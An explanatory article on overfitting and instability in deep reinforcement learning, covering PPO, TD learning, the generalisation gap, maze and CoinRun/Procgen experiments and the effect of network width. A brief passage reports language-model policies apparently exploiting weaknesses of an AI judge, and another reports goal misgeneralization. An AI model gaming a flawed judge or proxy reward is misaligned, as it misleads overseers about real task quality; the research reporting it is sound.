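# Overfitting and unstable test performance when large neural policies are trained by reinforcement learning on limited samples

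## What overfitting and instability mean in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, and this repeats until the episode ends. The environment can be a video game, a simulated robot or a set of automatically graded mathematics problems. The agent trains on a limited amount of experience, and it may overfit, which means it does well on that experience but badly elsewhere. Training may also be unstable. One form of instability is that the agent turns out very differently when training is repeated. People often blame both problems on the size of the neural network. Judging that claim requires knowing how the training works and which quantity each experiment measured.

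### How the agent learns

The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to its actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network. The network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent, which researchers usually approximate by width, depth or number of parameters. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

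Policy-gradient methods let the agent act for a while and then adjust the network so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable. The advantage, written A, is the measure of "better than expected": the return that followed an action, minus an estimate of what the state was worth. A second network, the critic, often supplies that estimate, and the policy network is then the actor. The trouble is that a batch of experience describes the policy that gathered it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that many optimisation steps on one batch often produce "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, PPO, maximises the average of

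min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy jumped with probability 0.10 in some state, and jumping turned out well. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.12 and is flat after that. If jumping turned out badly, the objective stops rewarding a further cut once the probability has fallen to 0.08. The "min" keeps the full penalty for a change in the wrong direction. None of this puts a wall around the policy, since updates made for the sake of other states can still carry the ratio past the limit.

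Clipping made a large difference in the original tests. Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that random play got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. The second average was negative because the trained policy ended up far worse than random on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the clipping formula as background to its own method.

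Temporal-difference (TD) learning takes another route and trains a network to estimate values. A Q-network estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. TD learning pushes that estimate towards the reward r just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, write the loss as the average of

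( r + γ·Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The bar over the first Q marks the target network, a copy of the Q-network that training leaves alone for a time. In the well-known DQN algorithm, as *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it, the program periodically resets this copy to match the current network. The copy slows the movement of the target but does not stop it. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out the contrast with supervised learning, where somebody has fixed the right answers before training begins.

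Mnih and colleagues also used a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) from which the learner draws random batches. Their buffer held the most recent million frames. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, and random draws break up that correlation. The buffer also dampens a feedback loop between the network's choices and its training data. If the network currently favours moving left, new data come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and when it switches to favouring the right, the data shift to that side. Mnih and colleagues thought that such loops could trap the parameters in a poor solution or make them diverge. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient steps per new transition, and Fu and colleagues vary it from 1 to 8. A higher ratio extracts more from each transition but makes the learner rely more heavily on the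 same limited data.

### What "limited samples" can mean

The phrase covers several shortages, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

An agent can have too few training levels even when it has plenty of transitions. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun in which a program generates each level from a number, so the experimenter can choose how many levels an agent trains on. They gave different agents fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and trained each agent for 256 million time steps. OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, estimates that these agents met each of their levels thousands to millions of times. More playing time would have given an agent with 100 levels more transitions, which it already had in abundance, but no new levels.

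In simulated robotics, by contrast, transitions are often scarce. The policy trains on a single task, such as making a two-legged body run, and the experimenter caps the number of steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) used a cap of 2 million.

For language models, the scarce resource is usually problems, or prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers and receives a reward when an automatic check accepts one. It can generate as many answers as the computing budget allows, but the set of problems is fixed, and each problem is roughly equivalent to a level in a game.

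Almost all studies use few repeated runs, because each run takes as much computation as the first. A run starts from a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the sampled actions. Schulman and colleagues used three seeds per robot task, and Henderson and colleagues used five. Additional runs help the experimenter judge how reliable an average is, but they don't improve any single policy.

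### The gap, the score and the spread

The idea of overfitting comes from supervised learning. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues illustrate it in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with noisy points scattered around a smooth curve. A straight line misses even the points it was fitted to. A polynomial of degree 10 passes close to all of them but goes wrong in between, because it has fitted the noise. Large networks are suspected of overfitting because a richer model has more ways to fit accidents of the sample. However, the textbook theory gives only upper bounds on the error a complex model might make on new data, which doesn't show that the error will be large. François-Lavet and colleagues add that deep networks generalise well in practice despite their many parameters.

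Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, carry the supervised measure over to policies. Write R(π, L) for the average return of policy π over a set of levels L. The generalisation gap is then

gap(π) = R(π, training levels) − R(π, unseen levels)

with the unseen levels drawn from the same distribution as the training levels. The same comparison works for other kinds of sample. Fu and colleagues, for instance, compare a critic's TD error on transitions from the replay buffer with its error on held-out transitions. (Errors should be low where returns should be high, so there the subtraction runs the other way.)

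The gap is easy to confuse with the test score, which is only the second term of the formula. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Networks A and B train on the same levels, with five runs each, and their training and test scores are averages over those runs.

| Network | Training score | Test score | Gap | Test scores of the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 |
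| B | 99 | 75 | 24 | 55, 60, 75, 90, 95 |

B overfits more in the sense that it has the larger gap between training and test scores, but it also has the better test score, so on these averages it is still the better choice for new levels. If B is the larger network, the statement "larger networks overfit" is true of the gap but misleading, because most readers will take it to mean that larger networks do worse on new levels.

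Kirk and colleagues see value in reporting the gap between training and test scores because benchmark tasks seldom resemble the eventual use, and a small gap gives some assurance that performance in a new setting will not fall far below performance in training. But they note that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and they recommend the test score as the main measure with the gap as a supplement. That seems right for questions about network size, because changing the size usually changes the training score too, and the gap can shrink merely because the agent has become worse at its training levels.

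The last column of the table shows a separate problem, which is variation between runs. Two of B's five runs scored below every run of A. B's average is 5 points higher than A's, but the standard error of B's average, a rough measure of how much it would change if somebody repeated the five runs, is about 8 points. This evidence is therefore not enough to tell which network is better on new levels. Henderson and colleagues found the same problem in practice when two groups of runs with identical settings but different seeds gave clearly different averages.

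"Instability" usually refers to this spread between runs, but it can also describe a single run whose score climbs and then collapses. Neither kind necessarily shows up in the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels. A policy that collapses during training scores badly on both, so its gap may be close to zero. The training score distinguishes overfitting from a failure of optimisation, since it stays high when a policy overfits but drops when optimisation fails.

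### Why ordinary training curves hide overfitting

Most papers on reinforcement learning plot return against training time. For much of the field's history, that return was measured in the same environment the agent trained in, as it is in the standard Atari and robot benchmarks. OpenAI's summary compares this to testing on the training set in supervised learning. Kirk and colleagues point out that if the training and test environments are identical, the two terms in the formula are equal and the gap is always zero, whatever the policy has learned. An agent that has memorised a sequence of button presses for one fixed level will produce the same curve as an agent that can play the game.

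Mnih and colleagues mention an early case from Atari. Another group had evolved game-playing networks by training them repeatedly against deterministic sequences, and the resulting strategies exploited design flaws in several games. Scores earned this way are poor evidence of skill beyond those sequences.

Even within one environment, an agent needs some generalisation to achieve a good return, because random starts and its own changing behaviour produce states it has not met before. Training scores can also indicate how well an agent generalises to new levels if the training levels never repeat. Cobbe and colleagues trained one set of agents on an unlimited supply of levels, about 2 million distinct ones in all. Because nearly every episode was a new level, they regarded the training score as a reasonable proxy for the test score.

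The discussion so far assumes that training levels and unseen levels come from the same source. A policy can also fail because the source has changed, as when a robot moves from a simulator to a real floor, which is different from overfitting to a small sample. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end of the level, a result that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates. The agents had not memorised their training levels, since they could handle obstacles in new ones. However many levels were added with the coin at the far right, "go right" and "get the coin" would have remained equally good rules, but placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly.

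### Two papers and four views

Writers sometimes cite Cobbe and colleagues together with Henderson and colleagues for the claim that larger networks overfit in reinforcement learning, though these are an odd pair to choose.

Cobbe and colleagues tested agents on held-out levels. They compared a three-layer convolutional network with a deeper design called IMPALA-CNN and with a deeper and wider version of IMPALA-CNN, and the larger networks did better on unseen levels. Their paper documents plenty of overfitting to small sets of levels, so it supports the claim that agents overfit, but not the claim that larger networks make overfitting worse. It also isn't a clean test of size, since IMPALA-CNN differs from the three-layer network in design as well as depth, and all of the agents trained with PPO on a small family of related games.

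In a study of reproducibility, Henderson and colleagues varied the hidden layers of the policy and value networks, from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300, for four algorithms on two simulated bodies. Some of the larger networks did far worse. But the study had no held-out test. The score was the average return over the last 100 episodes in the training task, so it can't be used to compute a generalisation gap. A low return means that the network failed to learn the training task, rather than that it memorised it.

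So the two results do not contradict each other, and neither supports the claim for which they are cited together. There are four views of how network size affects performance. The memorisation view is that a larger network can memorise the particular levels or problems in its training set, and so scores lower on new ones. The generalisation view is that a larger network is more likely to find features that hold across levels, and so scores higher on unseen levels given the same training levels. The optimisation view is that large networks fail because moving targets and oversized updates disrupt their training, which lowers even the training score. The noise view is that experimenters have run so few seeds, and results vary so much between seeds, that many reported differences between small and large networks might shrink or reverse if the experiments were repeated.

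## The case that large networks memorise their training samples

The memorisation view starts from the suspicion that a model with more capacity has more ways to fit chance patterns in its training sample. Statistical learning theory expresses this as a formula relating the generalisation gap to capacity and sample size.

### The capacity argument

If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and n training levels are drawn independently from the distribution of all levels, a single policy chosen before the draw should have an average return on those levels close to its average over all levels. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the training average is too high by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²).

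A trained policy breaks the condition, because training picked it for its score on these very levels. The usual repair is to demand a guarantee for every policy that training could have picked. If the network can represent M policies, the chance that at least one of them has a gap of ε or more is at most M·e^(−2nε²). Set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that the network can represent satisfies

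gap(π) ≤ √( (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Theorists call this a uniform bound because it holds for all M policies at once. It scales inversely with the square root of the sample size, so four times as many levels roughly halve it. The bound also depends on the network's capacity, through ln M. A network with k weights of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bk) policies, so ln M is at most about 0.69·b·k. For a large network, the bound therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights.

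With 10,000 levels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012 for a single policy, 0.029 for a policy chosen from a million, and 33 for a network with a million 32-bit weights. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 and a bound of 33 is uninformative. Reducing the network's bound to 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion levels.

So the bound gives a useful guarantee for small classes of policies, but for deep networks it does not predict whether the gap will be large or small. It contains only M, n and δ, so it is the same whether the levels share a simple rule or have nothing in common. It also does not predict double descent, in which test error peaks when a model is just able to fit its training data and falls again as the model grows.

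One problem is that the guarantee covers policies that training would never reach. The 2025 thesis *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* contrasts this traditional approach with a bound that accounts for some of the learning process, at least in the last layer. The number of parameters affects that bound only through the width of the last layer.

The capacity argument has more support when the training method does not favour some solutions over others. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) tested this in matrix factorisation, a simple model that multiplies several weight matrices together. Instead of adjusting the weights step by step with gradient descent, the experiment drew them at random until a draw fitted the training data. As the memorisation view predicts, the fitted draws generalised worse as the model became wider, until they did no better than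 weights drawn without looking at the data. But as the model became deeper, the fitted draws generalised better and came close to the results of gradient descent. Extra depth also adds weights, so the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation even here.

### How textbooks teach it

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2026) writes that a network "will overfit" and "perfectly memorize training examples" once its weights outnumber the observations. A fully connected network with d layers of n units has about n²·d weights, so doubling the width quadruples the weights. Plaat recommends reducing width and depth as an easy remedy. The wording is older than the 2026 date suggests, since he first published the book in November 2020 and the October 2026 version keeps a preface from April 2020. An undated Leiden University course page lists the book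 as mandatory reading.

The passage comes from an introduction to supervised image recognition, and "will" is too strong even there. The same chapter describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that won a 2012 image-recognition contest on a collection of 14 million pictures. Its designers needed remedies against overfitting, such as altered copies of the training images, but the network succeeded with more weights than images.

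Shrinking a network does not reliably reduce overfitting either. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) narrowed one layer of a six-layer image classifier from 100 units to 10, and the generalisation gap did not shrink steadily. The narrower layer produced a simpler representation of each image, but the network's output became more sensitive to small changes in its input, which offset the benefit.

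*Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), a paper on removing parts of a network during training, reviews studies of overfitting under the heading of overparametrisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that overfitting in this field "is not only neural-network overfitting", since an agent can also overfit to particular maps, traffic patterns or simulator bugs.

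### Mazes and digits with random rewards

Plaat's rule compares the number of weights with the number of observations, but in reinforcement learning it isn't obvious what counts as an observation. An agent trained on 100 levels may pass through millions of different states, and a policy network, which is usually smaller than an image classifier, may be too small to memorise them all. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues raised this possibility in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and designed an experiment to test it.

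Their agents moved around small grid mazes. The easiest was an empty room of 9 × 9 squares. Two objects were worth +1 each, two were worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 ended the episode, so a perfect score was 2.1. The experimenters trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on held-out mazes. The agents achieved perfect scores on all four training sets. But on new mazes in the empty room, convolutional networks (image-processing networks that apply the same small filters at every position) scored −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

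Next, the experimenters flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability, separately for every training maze, and kept the flips the same whenever that maze reappeared. With a flip probability of 0.5, an object's type gives no information about its reward, so an agent can score well only if its network recognises the individual maze and has stored which objects give positive rewards there. Convolutional networks had enough capacity to do this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes, with a training score of 2.0. For 10,000 mazes they reached 1.2, still far above the negative score of an untrained agent. Both groups scored −0.1 on held-out mazes with normal rewards.

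A different Zhang led a study of tasks with continuous states, such as balancing a pole or throwing a ball with a robot arm. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the starting state, as the maze study varied the level. They trained on 1 to 100 starts, tested on 100 others and averaged over five runs. In the throwing task, the average test return was about −101 after training on one start, −75 after two, −53 after five and −50 after 100, so five starts did nearly as well as 100. When they added four more goal boxes and told the agent which box was the target, a clear gap remained even with 100 starts.

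To test for memorisation, Amy Zhang and colleagues divided the range of one state variable, such as the angle of the pole, into three bins. With probability p, they multiplied the reward in a bin by a random number between −1 and 1, which stayed fixed for each start. They then scored the trained policies on the original reward. With a single start, the networks learned the random rewards. With 100 starts, networks with layers of 512 units could not store them all and mostly learned the true reward, until p reached 1 and performance collapsed. (The pole task is a forgiving test, because almost any policy that finds some positive reward there also keeps the pole up.)

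Their result about network size comes from another task. The agent saw a masked image of a handwritten digit, moved a small window to uncover parts of it and guessed the digit after each move. The experimenters assigned random labels to 10,000 training images. Their original network could not memorise all of these labels, so they switched to ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, which could. This is direct evidence for one premise of the memorisation view, that more capacity allows more memorisation. Because the 10,000 items were labelled images, the result doesn't show how many game levels a network of that size could memorise.

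### Random starts and sticky actions

An Atari-playing algorithm called Brute searched for good sequences of button presses without using the screen image, and it beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. A small disturbance ruins such a sequence, so experimenters began to add disturbances. Random starts put the agent in a different place at the beginning of each episode, and sticky actions sometimes make the game repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

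Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues first tried random starts and sticky actions during training to protect against overfitting, with a 25% chance that an action would stick. Random starts slightly improved test scores in the empty room, but the agents still fitted random mazes almost perfectly. Sticky actions changed little. In larger rooms with obstacles, the two techniques together made it harder to fit a large number of random mazes, but serious overfitting remained.

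The techniques were no better at detecting memorisation. When the experimenters trained agents normally and then added the disturbances to their training mazes, agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. This is because a neural policy, unlike Brute, reads the agent's position from the image at every step. In one recorded episode, an agent chose to go right but the game pushed it up, so it moved back down and tried again. Its memorised solution could tolerate small deviations from the route. Starting agents far from their usual route could expose memorisation in those trained on only 10 mazes, but not in those that had memorised random rewards in thousands of mazes, because the latter had learned to navigate. Testing agents on held-out mazes is therefore more reliable than adding disturbances to their training mazes.

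### Why the ability to memorise is not enough

In a maze with random rewards, no rule carries over to other mazes, so memorising is the only way to score. In a maze with ordinary rewards, a network can reach the same training score by memorising or by learning which objects are good. The uniform bound covers both solutions but doesn't predict which one training will find. The random-reward experiments show that the network has enough capacity to memorise, but not that training leads it to memorise when there is a rule to learn.

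In the maze experiments, convolutional networks had enough capacity to memorise the random rewards of 1,000 mazes. Yet networks of the same kind, trained on 1,000 ordinary mazes, scored 2.0 out of 2.1 on new ones, so whatever they memorised did little harm. With only 10 ordinary mazes they failed on new ones, which means that a real signal does not prevent overfitting when the sample is too small to reveal the rule. That failure shows the effect of too few training mazes, and it would be evidence against large networks only if smaller ones had done better.

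Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues also trained bigger convolutional networks and fully connected networks. The scores below are for the empty room, where the maximum is 2.1.

| Network | Training score on 10,000 random-reward mazes | Test score after 10 ordinary mazes | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
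| Bigger convolutional | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The bigger convolutional networks memorised the most, yet on ordinary mazes they generalised about as well as the standard ones. The fully connected networks memorised less than the bigger convolutional ones and generalised worse than either. The experimenters attribute this to how well each network suits the task. A convolutional network tends to treat an object the same way wherever it appears, and in ordinary mazes an object's value does not depend on its position. The experimenters therefore argue that a tighter bound should be based on the complexity of the trained network, which depends on the task, rather than on everything the architecture could represent.

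Partly random rewards are a harder test for large networks because they contain both a rule to learn and noise to memorise. With 10,000 mazes and a flip probability of 0.4, using the bigger convolutional networks raised the training score from 1.2 to 1.6 and the test score from 0.5 to 0.6. The gap between the two scores widened from 0.7 to 1.0, as expected if large networks memorise their training samples, but the test score did not fall.

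This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive. Each score is the average of the best three of 20 runs, ranked by training score, and the architecture and learning rate were chosen at random for each run. The pool of "bigger" networks also included two of the standard designs. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

### Recent evidence on larger policies

Recent experiments have produced overfitted agents. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, a 2025 study of simulated attacks on computer networks, a policy trained on four fixed scenarios earned an average reward of 195 on them but failed on 100 new ones. A policy trained on unlimited scenarios earned 167 on both old and new scenarios. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO on a single level for 30 million steps and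 reported steady training scores but low scores on unseen levels. Neither comparison varied the size of the network.

Overfitting to a small number of transitions is also well documented. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared several explanations for poor learning from few transitions in simulated control tasks and identified high TD error on held-out transitions as the main cause. But this overfitting is not a reason to prefer small networks. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) found that Q-learning overfits when samples are few, but that larger networks still performed better because small ones could not represent the values accurately enough. Fu and colleagues likewise found that large training batches made overfitting worse in small critics.

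There seem to be few clear cases where a larger policy does worse on held-out levels than a smaller one trained on the same levels. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) reports a result that comes close. It trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a collection of generated games, and raised the resolution of the input images for networks of several widths. For the Impala design at twice the standard width, test scores fell as resolution rose, while training scores improved slightly. At three times the standard width, test scores rose slightly. If excess capacity had caused the drop, the wider network's test scores should have fallen at least as much. The experiment also varied the images as well as the network.

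A low held-out score can also depend on how the policy selects actions during testing. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports a policy that scored 5.1 times as high as random play on held-out levels when it sampled actions from its own probabilities, but below random play when it always took its most probable action. Two studies that differ in this choice could reach different conclusions about how badly the same network had overfitted.

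*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language-model policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score well with another language model acting as judge, and measured their quality with a separate reference. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline at around step 130, compared with step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experimenters caution that these curves do not prove extra capacity harmful. A policy may also exploit a flawed judge without memorising its training problems.

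A study that did vary model size found no decline in test scores as models grew. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained teams of agents from recorded data, on tasks that included a simulated warehouse. In three further sets of tasks, both training and test performance rose with model size up to a threshold and then levelled off.

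## The case that larger networks generalise better

The generalisation view focuses on the number of distinct training levels rather than the number of weights. If an agent trains on only a few levels, a habit that happens to work on them earns as much reward as a real rule of the game. Experiments with random rewards showed that larger networks can memorise more, but with enough variety in the levels, they also seem to find the real rule more often. Most of the evidence comes from CoinRun and Procgen, the collection of games that grew out of CoinRun.

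### Two networks on CoinRun

In CoinRun, obstacles kill the agent on contact and the coin is the only reward, so the scores below are effectively the percentage of levels solved. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets ranging from 100 levels to an unbounded supply. They used five seeds for each set size and drew new training levels for each seed, so the spread between runs reflects chance in both the choice of levels and the training. They then tested each agent on new levels without further training, averaging over 10,000 episodes.

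The smaller network, Nature-CNN, has three convolutional layers. IMPALA-CNN has 15 layers and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. The gaps in the table are differences between unrounded scores.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Test | Gap | IMPALA-CNN: training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
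| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly all of those levels and about two thirds of new ones. Their test scores differ by 0.2 points, far less than the spread between runs. With 500 training levels, IMPALA-CNN scores almost 10 points higher than Nature-CNN on new levels. The larger network therefore has an advantage only when the training levels are varied enough, but it then generalises much better from the same number of levels. With 2,000 training levels, it scores slightly above the 90.0 that Nature-CNN reaches with an unlimited supply.

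A network can score higher on new levels because it has a smaller gap between training and test scores or because it has a higher training score. With 500 training levels, the smaller gap accounts for 8.4 points of IMPALA-CNN's 9.7-point lead, and the higher training score accounts for 1.3. With 16,000 levels, the smaller gap accounts for only 1.4 points of its 10.2-point lead, and the higher training score accounts for 8.8. Nature-CNN hardly overfits with 16,000 levels, but it solves only 89% of the levels it trains on. A larger network can learn the training levels better without overfitting less, so the best evidence that IMPALA-CNN overfits less comes from the results for 500 and 2,000 levels.

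Cobbe and colleagues then tried a larger version, IMPALA-Large, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. (A channel is the output of one filter, so more channels make a wider network.) IMPALA-Large did better still with unbounded levels and with 500, though they tested it with three runs and a single set of 500 levels. Beyond that size they saw diminishing returns, while training time rose sharply. They still expected much larger networks to generalise better and left the question to later work.

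Two related games needed even more levels. In RandomMazes, an IMPALA-CNN agent with an added memory layer scored 92 on its training mazes and 68 on new ones after training on 1,000 mazes, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, where coins are scattered over a larger level, the test score rose from 2.2 with 100 levels to 15.9 with an unbounded supply. The training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then climbed to 16.0. In supervised learning, by contrast, the training score usually gets worse as the training set grows. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills from some levels help the agent with others. They did not compare networks of different sizes in either game.

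### Regularisation and random actions

On the memorisation view, anything that restrains a network should reduce overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues tested four restraints on the standard IMPALA-CNN with 500 training levels: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training; data augmentation, which in their version covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours; and batch normalisation, which rescaled the output of each layer to a common range. All four improved generalisation, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining L2 regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation gave slightly better test scores than any one of them alone, which suggested to Cobbe and colleagues that the three methods address similar causes of overfitting.

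Randomness in the agent's behaviour helped more than any of these. The experimenters added it either by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one or by raising PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards keeping the action probabilities spread out. The comparison is slightly uneven because these agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as most of the others. The result also differs from the maze experiments, where sticky actions changed little. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary between games and to be smaller in games that already involve a lot of chance.

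These results do not favour small networks, because L2 regularisation changes the values that the weights take in training without reducing the number of weights. IMPALA-CNN overfitted less with an L2 penalty than without one, and even without the penalty it overfitted less than the smaller Nature-CNN. Constraining the solution is a different intervention from reducing the number of weights, although textbooks often list the two together as remedies.

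### Procgen's sixteen games

One platform game is a narrow basis for a general claim. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built Procgen, a set of 16 games, each with its own level generator, that includes mazes, shooting games and a harder CoinRun. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with four seeds, and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games the training score rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

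A further experiment showed how misleading a training score can be when the sequence of levels is fixed. The agent began every episode on the same first level, moved to the next only after completing the current one, and ended the episode if it failed. This setup roughly imitates ordinary training on Atari games. Agents rarely got past the 20th level, but in most games they became competent at the first several, and their training curves suggested steady progress. When the experimenters tested them on randomly chosen levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

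Cobbe and colleagues next varied the size of the network. They multiplied the number of channels in every layer of IMPALA-CNN by k = 1, 2 or 4 and divided the learning rate by √k. The correction was needed because wider layers start with smaller weights, so an unchanged step would be larger relative to the weights it alters. Nothing else differed between the three widths. To average over games with different scoring, they rescaled each return R as

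(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min is the score of a policy trained with the screen hidden from it and R_max is roughly the best achievable score. With 500 training levels, wider networks scored higher on unseen levels. They also learned faster when the supply of levels was unlimited. The gains were fairly consistent, though larger in some games than in others. Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

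The averages come from three seeds, and three widths are too few to show whether test scores improve steadily with size or dip in between, as they would under double descent. But this is a much cleaner test than comparing Nature-CNN with IMPALA-CNN, and its results also favour larger networks.

### Size or design

The main objection to the CoinRun result is that IMPALA-CNN's depth or residual connections, rather than its size, could explain its better test scores. The IMPALA-Large result leaves this open because that network added both depth and width. The Procgen experiment answers the objection for width, since its three IMPALA networks differed in width but had the same depth and connections.

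Even there, it is less clear what "size" means. The Procgen paper estimates that multiplying the channels by k multiplies the parameters by about k². *Impoola*, a 2025 study of image-processing networks for reinforcement learning, counted 626,256 parameters in its standard IMPALA-CNN and 1,441,680 in the version with twice the channels, which is 2.3 times as many, not the four times that k² would give. The weights between convolutional layers do grow with k², but 84% of the standard network's weights are in one dense layer near the end, where every input connects to every unit. That layer stays at 256 units, so its weights grow only in proportion to k. The parameter count therefore mostly reflects the dense layer and is a poor measure of the size of the convolutional layers that process the image.

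Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, also report that a larger network generalises better, but they changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of size. They started with VSOP, a policy-gradient algorithm designed to explore more widely than PPO, and gave its network the last eight frames of the game instead of one, and filters that slide across time as well as across the image. The larger version had twice the channels, but also 16 frames, a quarter of the batch size, one pass over each batch of experience instead of three, and a lower learning rate. On the rescaled measure, the average test score was 0.42 for plain VSOP and 0.64 for the larger version. It is unknown how much of that improvement came from width, and Jesson and Jiang acknowledge that they lacked the computing time to vary the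 frames and the channels separately.

One result in the same paper weakly supports the memorisation view. When Jesson and Jiang gave PPO the eight frames and the new filters, its test scores did not improve, and in some games they fell. They hypothesise that PPO collects repetitive experience, which larger models are more prone to memorise. However, this experiment did not change the number of channels in PPO's network. In the Procgen experiment, which did add channels, PPO's test scores improved.

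Pooling experiments give a better idea of where extra weights help. Convolutional layers produce a stack of small maps, each recording where in the image some feature appears. IMPALA-CNN flattens this stack, so every position on every map becomes a separate input to the dense layer. The double-width network has 64 maps of 8 × 8 positions, which gives 4,096 inputs to 256 units, or about 1.05 million weights. Global average pooling replaces each map with its average value, so the dense layer has only 64 inputs and about 17,000 weights. This reduces the whole network from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488.

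The idea for *Impoola* came from a programming mistake. Code meant to prune weights throughout the network during training removed them only from the dense layer, and the agent still played well with a tiny fraction of that layer left. The paper then compares flattened and pooled networks on all 16 Procgen games, using PPO, 200 training levels per game and five runs. The largest pooled network had four times the standard number of channels, and the largest flattened one had three times. The pooled network scored 17% higher on new levels than the flattened one, with 35% fewer parameters.

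At double width, the flattened network came close to the pooled one on the training levels but was further behind on new levels, so pooling mainly reduced overfitting. On a harder setting of the games, with more levels and longer training, the pooled network was ahead on the training levels too. A likely reason for the overfitting is that a flattened network can learn a separate response for every position on the screen. Shifting the fish in one game by a few pixels changed the flattened network's action probabilities considerably, while the pooled network's stayed fairly stable. Pooling helped most in games where the view does not follow the agent. In CoinRun, where the agent is always at the centre of the view, the flattened network was ahead early in training on the easier setting and then showed signs of overfitting.

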